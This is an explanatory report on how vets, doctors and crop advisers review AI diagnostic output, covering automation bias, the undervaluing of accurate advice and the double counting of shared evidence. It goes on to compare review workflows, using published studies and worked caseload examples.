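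The same readers did better with the AI on the 14 cancer-free cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% alone. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the team concludes that readers may dismiss false marks, so vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers. But readers might simply have recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round, which would have both lowered sensitivity and raised specificity.

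Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane interprets the results as a narrowing of the visual search, but a 6% reduction hardly accounts for the loss of almost half of the detections. Readers may often have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling them to look more carefully would achieve little.

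Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training in how to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

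That difference averages the three flawed cases with three sound ones. If the doctors did as well on the sound cases as the other group, they were right on only about 62% of the flawed ones. Some of them never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this one compared flawed advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so it doesn't show how many doctors would have been wrong on their own.

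In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 56.9% of doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis, but so did 40.4% of doctors who had not seen it. The 16.5-point difference was not statistically significant.

Wrong advice from people can be just as harmful as wrong advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. Some apparent excessive trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

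Reviews by Goddard and colleagues in 2012 and by Lyell and Coiera in 2017 are usually cited for two older estimates, that 6% to 11% of consultations ended in a harmful switch and that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The 26% is a relative increase, so it would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%. The increase was much larger for Taib's readers, whose risk of missing a cancer doubled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable, so an average over many settings is a poor guide to its strength in any one clinic.

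### Giving good advice too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite problem. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its prediction with a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

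Yet the AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, while the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did use the AI, moving their estimates about 18% closer to its predictions. They improved when it gave a disease a very low probability but got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own reading and to the AI's prediction. Someone who combined the two perfectly would give each a weight of 1, after allowing for overlap between them. The radiologists gave 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI's prediction. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

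"Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. The weights come from 68 of the 227 radiologists, who read the same cases both with and without the AI. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so the finding that the AI did not help on average is better supported than the explanation for it.

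Doctors have underused language models too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written cases and let only some of them use a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for doctors without it, but that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases favour the model because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

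A similar pattern appears in real consultations. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts from a language model and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, although some clinicians may have known things about the patient that they hadn't written down.

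### Counting the same shadow twice

An invented veterinary example shows why treating the AI as independent can do harm. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rayed dogs have an obstruction. A suspicious shadow appears on the X-rays of 300 dogs, and half of them are obstructed. The AI also detects the shadow, along with finer details the vet can't see, and sorts the dogs into three groups.

| AI output | Shadow on the X-ray? | Dogs | Obstructed |
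|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | 150 | 100 (67%) |
| Possible | Yes | 150 | 50 (33%) |
| Unlikely | No | 700 | 50 (7%) |

A vet who sees the shadow puts the chance of obstruction at 50%. If the AI then outputs "possible", the vet should lower that estimate to 33%, because only a third of the dogs in that group are obstructed. The AI's output already accounts for the shadow, and the rest of the image makes obstruction less likely.

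A vet who forgets that the AI has used the same shadow will count it twice and raise their estimate of the chance of obstruction when they should lower it. The chance is 20% across all 1,000 dogs and 33% in the "possible" group, so the output looks like further evidence of an obstruction. It doubles the odds, from 1:4 to 1:2. Doubling the vet's own odds of 1:1 gives 2:1, or 67%.

Underweighting the AI shrinks this factor. A weight of 0.26 turns a factor of 2 into 2^0.26, or about 1.2, so the vet ends with odds of 1.2:1, or 55%. The weight of 0.88 on the vet's own view has no effect here because the vet's own odds are even. The table gives the vet's final estimate for both outputs.

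| AI output | Correct estimate | Vet treats the AI as independent | Vet also gives it a weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 67% | 89% | 63% |
| Possible | 33% | 67% | 55% |

When the output is "likely", the two mistakes nearly cancel. When it is "possible", the vet ends at 55%, which is further from the correct 33% than the original 50%. Telling this vet to trust the AI more would push the estimate even further off, to 67%. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could not have this effect, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct estimate than one who doesn't move.

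In this example, the vet can avoid the problem by knowing what evidence the AI has already used. If the vet feels a mass in the dog's belly, that is evidence the AI lacked, and the vet can reasonably add it to the AI's output, but looking at the shadow again provides nothing to add.

### How far expertise protects

Expertise could make reviewers less willing to follow advice in general or better at telling when it is wrong, but only the second reliably improves a review. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* allows a rough comparison of the two effects, because doctors at three levels diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI diagnosis. The table covers the 499 cases in which the doctor and the AI initially disagreed. Some figures come from subtracting the published subgroups from the totals.

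| | Disagreements | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Rejections that ended in a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis about twice as often as senior residents, but their rejections were no more likely to be right. Both groups did much better than junior residents. The numbers are small, and the professors may have disagreed with the AI mainly on harder images. Still, the results suggest that some training helps doctors choose when to reject advice, while further seniority may mostly make them more reluctant to accept it.

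In the same study, doctors corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's diagnosis. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the doctor's original diagnosis, so wrong advice can't explain the change.

Reluctance to follow advice was stronger in dermatology. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that professionals resisted wrong advice about 85% of the time but switched to right advice only about 10% of the time. In a separate art task, non-experts resisted wrong advice 67% of the time and switched to right advice 31%.

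Resisting 85% of wrong advice is less impressive than it sounds, because these professionals were right only about half the time alone. If people with the same habits used an AI that was 90% accurate and erred independently of them, about 55% of their final answers would be right, because they would reject most of the advice that could have corrected them. The non-experts' results point to the same trade-off, since those who did better when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right.

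Results for radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, are more encouraging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall and 13.0 for students. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall but 9.6 for students. Qualified participants seem to have been harder to mislead than students, while still benefiting from correct feedback.

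*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast, but it depends on ten decisions. When the AI was wrong, trainees made the right decision in none of four cases and fully trained clinicians in four of six. If training made no difference, a split this uneven would still arise about one time in 14. When the AI was right, trainees did slightly better, with 11 right decisions out of 16 compared with nine for trained clinicians.

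Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of their radiologists improved with AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which they cite, Martin found that how well radiologists knew their own accuracy was a better predictor. This makes sense because a reviewer who disagrees with the AI has to judge which of them is more likely to be wrong.

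### Soldiers and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

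Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they classified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public got 52% right, about what guessing would give. Someone who is guessing loses very little by accepting advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice images measure skill only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

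The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that cadets underused the AI as much as the public did. That figure is hard to accept because the AI was right in roughly half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject almost all of its correct advice. The number of trials analyzed suggests that they include ones where the participant had already answered correctly. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice.

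Even without these problems, one comparison could not settle how much expertise protects against wrong advice. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies with similar levels of automation disagreed about whether experts in a field show automation bias. Experts' knowledge can protect them only if the experiment lets them use it, and Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions partly to artificial tasks and too little testing with the system's intended users.

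### How the same reviewer can do both

Experts can underuse an AI, giving its advice less weight on average than its accuracy deserves, and still defer to it in a particular case where it is wrong.

Suppose a vet is right about 70 of 100 X-rays, an AI is right about 90, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree about 34 X-rays, and the AI is right about 27 of those. If the vet can't tell which disagreements the AI got wrong, the most accurate policy is to accept its answer every time. The vet then gets 90 right but catches none of the AI's errors. If the vet instead keeps the original answer in a random half of the disagreements, the total falls to about 80. This vet underuses the AI and still follows about half of the 7 wrong answers that could have been caught.

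*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study of 34 participants, mostly nurses, found that they accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of correct ones, excluding missing answers. At those rates, if they reviewed a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, about 17% of their final decisions would be wrong, even if they replaced every error they rejected with the right answer.

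Whether reviewers reject correct advice or accept wrong advice depends partly on how sure they are. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that no disease was present. A vet might therefore cling to a mistaken view of a familiar skin problem but accept a mistaken report on an unfamiliar scan. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Contradictory advice is useful only if the reviewer then looks for new evidence.

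The form of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors followed a wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when the model listed possible diagnoses, but in 25% to 31% when it gave its standard answer. The list apparently made the wrong diagnosis more persuasive, although it might be expected to encourage doubt.

Claims about the system can have a similar effect. Kahn's cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in training. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the advice was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless regard the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. A vet who reads "clinically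 validated" on a vendor's website may respond as the cadets did.

Reviewers' behavior also changes as they get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans for blood clots in the lungs. They initially rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted almost all of them.

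The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled over the period, which would have given them a reason to check less. Reading speed and patient mortality did not change, so there is no sign of serious harm, but most missed or falsely diagnosed clots would not show up in mortality figures. Lyell and Coiera's review, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, gives some grounds for concern because people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

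### What carries over to vets and crop advisers

Vets in general practice almost certainly face the risk of omission errors too. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed most of the cancers that the AI had not marked. A vet without specialist training, looking at the same X-ray as the AI, has less skill to rely on. Inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions were 20% accurate, which is close to the rate at which veterinary pathologists caught errors on their hardest task. However, the two figures measure different things and come from tests with unusually many errors.

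Double counting also applies to veterinary and crop diagnosis, because it depends on the reviewer and the AI sharing evidence, not on the profession. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gained only modestly from information that the AI lacked, but that information was just the clinical history, whereas a vet can also examine the animal and order tests.

The low weight that radiologists gave to AI predictions is a poor guide to how vets in general practice will respond. Reading X-rays is a radiologist's main job, so a vet who is less sure of their own reading will probably give the AI more weight than 0.26. More scepticism might also do less harm in a vet's case, because the AI in the chest X-ray experiment was more accurate than most of its reviewers, whereas the veterinary services that Ma and colleagues tested often missed obstructions. A vet may be right to give little weight to a report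 of no obstruction from one of those services.

Crop advisers probably vary more than vets. An agronomist who has seen a disease hundreds of times may behave like the dermatologists, rejecting correct advice as well as wrong advice. An extension officer who faces an unfamiliar disease is more like the members of the public who were guessing at aircraft, and would probably benefit more from a laboratory test than from a warning about automation bias.

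## Choosing who looks first, which cases get review, and how much time it takes

A clinic or advisory service can arrange reviews in five main ways. They differ in when the reviewer sees the AI output and whether a person reviews every case.

| Workflow | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the AI output at once | Output that clashes with what the reviewer sees or knows | Plausible false findings, and problems the AI left out | One reading per case |
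| Reviewer answers first, then sees the output | Wrong output that contradicts a firm first answer | The reviewer's own mistakes, if the reviewer won't revise | About the same in the one veterinary test |
| AI stays silent unless it disagrees | Slips by the reviewer | Mistakes that both make | One reading per case, plus each disagreement |
| AI sorts the cases and people see only some | Errors in the cases people see | Every error in the rest | Least |
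| A specialist gets the difficult cases | Errors beyond the first reviewer's skill | Errors in cases that nobody refers | A fee and a wait |

### Answering before seeing the AI output

The best evidence on the order of review comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise. The reference diagnosis was a majority vote of radiologists, so the first four rows of the table cover only findings on which radiologists rarely disagree.

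| | Output shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Noticed a finding the AI had missed | 73% | 75% |
| Rejected a false finding by the AI | 59% | 64% |
| Images on which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Answering first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. Differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first reduces total errors only when 0.04*e* > 0.02(1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate, so the AI must be wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this experiment was wrong on 6% of findings. The commercial services that Ma and colleagues tested missed 31% to 77% of intestinal obstructions, so a vet looking for an obstruction has a better reason to answer first.

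The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's, so their results are close to what they would have achieved without it. Because the AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, they missed most of the help it could have given them by keeping their first answers.

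Answering first did not take measurably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. But radiologists who answered first felt less strongly that the AI had sped them up, rating it 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also seemed less willing to use such a tool in daily work.

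Whether radiologists saw the AI's flag before or after answering mattered mainly for minor findings. When the AI flagged something that would need immediate care, 67% of radiologists' answers agreed with it if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered first. For other flags, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists worked from a single X-ray without a clinical history and knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers, so the figures may differ in a clinic.

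These specialists also found about three-quarters of what the AI had missed, far more than the pathologists and breast radiologists in the earlier experiments. One reason may be that their form listed all 33 findings, which reminded them to look for each one. A clinic could do something similar by having the vet mark each item on a short list of serious findings as present or absent, whatever the AI report contains.

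### Other ways to make reviewers think

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's suggestion is one of several measures that researchers call cognitive forcing, because they interrupt quick acceptance of the suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested three such measures. They showed 199 people online photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

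The three forcing measures worked about equally well. When the AI was wrong, participants in the forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once, and they found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People without any AI were right on 49% of the same items, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. Total accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%), so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the items the AI got right, from roughly 72% to 67%.

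Participants found the forced versions more complex to use. The people who liked and trusted the system most did worst on the items it got wrong, which suggests that a clinic shouldn't choose a workflow by asking staff which they prefer.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. Asking people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong has reduced over-reliance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), but the most effective measures also tend to frustrate users most. A clinic might therefore reserve those measures for findings that would lead to surgery or euthanasia.

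With language models, whether the clinician or the AI looks first seems to matter little on average. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a chatbot customised for joint diagnosis, either before or after they made their own assessment. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that they scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that clinicians took 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 with it second. The differences in score and time between the two orders were not statistically significant, and the averages do not show what happened when the AI was wrong.

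In the nephrology trial, doctors rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the AI's. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it, while the model alone did so in 77.1%. Like the veterinary radiologists, they were hard to mislead but often didn't use the model's correct answers.

Answering first makes reviewers look at the evidence, but some still defer to the machine after looking. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe a flight simulation in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine although their instruments contradicted the instruction, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. For such cases, Jovchevski and colleagues propose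 software that prompts the reviewer with questions or presents evidence against its own recommendation.

The AI should also give its answer without seeing the reviewer's opinion. A vet who types "I think this is pancreatitis" before asking a chatbot for a diagnosis may get the same opinion back. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's view can make a model's advice better or worse.

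### An AI that appears only when it disagrees

When the AI works as a silent second reader, the vet reads the X-ray alone and sees the AI's output only if the two answers differ. The AI cannot influence the vet's first reading, but it can catch a mistake made by a tired vet. If both miss the same obstruction, the vet gets no alert.

Review time depends on how often the reviewer and the AI disagree. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists and the AI disagreed on about 11% of findings, or almost four of the 33 findings listed for each image. The researchers chose difficult images, so disagreements may be less frequent in routine work, but a clinic would still be wise to limit disagreement alerts to a few serious findings. A vet may also dismiss an alert, as radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings usually did when the AI contradicted them.

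One way to avoid this problem is to have someone else settle the disagreement. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule under which a person and an AI answer separately, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. The researchers simulated these teams by combining answers that people had already given without AI, using ten datasets that included skin cancer and colonoscopy. They compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice.

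The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The rule accepts a wrong AI answer if either the first person or the tie-breaker agrees with it. If each would independently reject the answer 70% of the time, both would reject it only 49% of the time. The rule was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people who had already given a different answer switched to its advice only 34% of the time.

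This rule suits a clinic that wants to make good use of an accurate model, but it is a poor way to catch the model's errors. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest having the most skilled person break ties, so that this person spends time only on disputed cases. In their simulations, a strong tie-breaker improved results no matter who had read the case first, while a weak one led to slightly worse results than ordinary AI advice did.

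### Letting the AI decide what people see

If reviewers see only the cases an AI flags, they can't catch its errors in the rest. By Vetology's figures for segmental distension, vets who looked only at flagged X-rays would read 79 of 1,000 and miss six affected dogs in the group with 2% prevalence. In the group with 25% prevalence, they would read 227 and miss 73. This saves most of the reading in both groups, but it would be reckless in the second, where a vet already suspects an obstruction. It is safer to use the AI only to set the order of the queue. Someone still reads every X-ray, although a dog whose obstruction the AI missed may wait longer.

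The argument for sorting cases, so that only some get review, is that people do not always improve on the model. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, raises the possibility that supervision by doctors sometimes lowers accuracy. This is most likely where the model is almost always right. Sorting lets reviewers spend their time on other cases, but only if the software can identify them.

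Software can also show people every case but withhold AI output that is likely to be wrong. Designers often assume the reviewer will then decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. The table covers the predictions the system treated as likely to be wrong.

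| | No AI | Output shown | Output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the output prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you", and some may have taken it to mean the AI had found nothing. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. All the clinicians had confirmed before starting that they understood the message, so clearer wording may not be enough.

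The test also favored the software, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real product would show some wrong predictions.

Veterinary software that describes the liver and kidneys but withholds its output on the bowel could mislead a vet in the same way. The software would be safer if it required the vet to make their own entry for the bowel before closing the report.

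Withholding some advice also changes how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight financial decisions, and the AI gave some of them no advice on two of the middle decisions. On the last two decisions, people who considered themselves experts accepted 53.3% of the advice if the AI had withheld some earlier and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower when the AI had withheld advice, at 68.1% compared with 73.4%. All the advice was sound, so the experiment shows that self-described experts became more receptive but doesn't show whether they got better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI commented less often, a vet tired of constant comments might pay more attention to the remaining ones, including any that were wrong.

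### When to refer a case

Referral can catch errors that a general-practice vet cannot see, but someone has to decide to refer, and AI output may make that less likely. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who automatically saw AI advice suspended judgement much less often than people without it, and their accuracy was about 20 points lower. Higher stakes made them only slightly more willing to admit doubt. A vet who would have sent a puzzling X-ray to a radiologist may feel that the AI report has settled the matter.

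Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists which findings they would want a colleague to check. When radiologists identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had first answered on their own. People may feel less need for a second opinion once they have committed to an answer.

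A written rule is therefore safer than relying on reviewers to refer cases when they feel unsure. A clinic might refer every disagreement about a serious finding. It might also refer every dog that is still vomiting after a day without a diagnosis, even if the vet and the AI agree, because they may both have made the same error. The specialist should read the X-ray before seeing either answer. For crops, a laboratory test of a sample takes the place of the specialist's reading, and the rule has to leave time for the result to arrive before the grower sprays.

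### Making it as easy to reject as to accept

Reviewers let more errors through when correcting them takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly read greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the "AI" values themselves. Some participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

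Having to supply the right value, rather than just click to reject a wrong one, discouraged participants from rejecting values. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

A clinic should make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it, because it can fix a careless rejection later, but nobody rechecks a wrong output that a reviewer has accepted. Either should take one click, and a report shouldn't count as accepted just because nobody has touched it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct what the first group rejects. A vet could reject a report between appointments and leave the correction to a colleague, who might also notice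 that the AI had been right. An extension officer should likewise be able to stop a wrong draft without rewriting it on the spot.

Making rejection easy helps only if the reviewer can recognise the error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of the errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

### Training, caseload and loss of skill

Warnings did not help Skitka's students, and a course on AI did not stop flawed advice from misleading doctors in the Pakistani trial. Practice on known errors seems more promising. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, Casu (2026) recommends practising on cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong, but he cites no trial of such exercises and works for a company that sells AI software for pathology. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues offers a little indirect support. When the system withheld its output,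 clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed treatments only 2 points more often than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for the others. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

A practice set needs correct AI outputs as well as wrong ones, or vets will learn to reject everything. It also needs cases in which the AI left something out, since Skitka's training on both omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. Vets should learn the reference diagnosis right after each answer, which they seldom do in ordinary work.

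Paying for accuracy and selecting sceptical reviewers are less reliable ways to catch errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but four of the seven AI-supplied values that counted towards their scores were wrong. With a model that is right nine times in ten, equally sceptical reviewers could introduce more errors than they catch.

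Reviewers seem to accept more wrong AI answers as they work through a long run of cases. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to name the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with an AI answer above each. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 47% to 60% on the fitted trend. The time per biography also fell. Splitting the work into ten short sessions brought no clear benefit, and participants found the many sessions annoying. The experiment was too small to set a caseload limit, so a clinic would have to compare the share of AI errors its own reviewers catch early and late in a shift. Training won't help staff who don't have time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias.

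Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Casu writes that researchers have documented this loss in radiology, colonoscopy and pathology, and Berger and colleagues cite early evidence that students learn less when they use AI as a crutch. Neither gives evidence from vets or crop advisers. The risk still matters because a vet who gets worse at reading X-rays without AI will also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the clinic's records won't show the decline.

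Berger and colleagues also cite more encouraging results from people who use AI only some of the time or who attempt the problem themselves first. Short experiments on accuracy miss this reason for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output. A practice can also have each vet read some X-rays without AI every month and compare those readings with later diagnoses.

### A practice with 40 X-ray studies a day

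The figures in this example are assumed. For each X-ray study, the vet decides whether the animal needs treatment or further tests that day. The AI is wrong on eight of the 40 studies. A vet reading alone is right on 60% of the studies the AI gets wrong and 85% of those it gets right, because poor X-rays mislead both. A vet who sees the AI output from the start is right on 50% and 95%, respectively. A reading takes four minutes whether the vet sees the AI output at the start or only after reading alone.

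| Workflow | Minutes a day | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Vet sees the output at once | 160 | 5.6 |
| Vet answers first and revises 5% of disagreements | 160 | 8.0 |
| Vet answers first, and a second vet reads the same X-ray if the AI disagrees | 198 | 5.8 |
| Vet answers first, and a second vet re-examines the animal if the AI disagrees | 304 | 4.2 |

A vet who answers first and then ignores the AI leaves as many errors as one who accepts every AI report without review. Having a second vet look at the same X-ray adds 38 minutes and only brings errors back to about the level of the simplest workflow. A second vet who examines the animal and does an ultrasound does better, assuming this takes 15 minutes and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Compared with showing the output at once, this workflow takes 144 more minutes and prevents 1.4 errors, or 100 minutes per error. That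 might be reasonable for suspected obstructions but not for mild arthritis.

The ranking depends on how strongly the model's output influences the vet. If vets who see the output from the start catch only 25% of its errors, roughly the share pathologists caught on their hardest task, that workflow leaves 7.6 wrong decisions. In that case, having a second vet read the disputed X-rays prevents almost two errors a day for 38 minutes of work.

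### An advisory service with 300 leaf photographs a day

Suppose an app misdiagnoses 60 of 300 photographs, and the service can spare 300 minutes a day for review. An officer could check every photograph for one minute. Alternatively, the app could select the 60 photographs with the lowest confidence scores, and the officer could spend five minutes on each, asking the grower about the field and requesting pictures of other leaves. All these figures are assumptions, and we also assume that half of the selected photographs are misdiagnosed.

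| | One minute on all 300 | Five minutes on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 300 | 300 |
| Catch rate on the photographs reviewed | 30% | 70% |
| False override rate on the photographs reviewed | 3% | 5% |
| Wrong diagnoses that nobody reviews | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong diagnoses that pass review | 42 | 9 |
| Correct diagnoses spoiled | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong diagnoses sent to growers | 49.2 | 40.5 |

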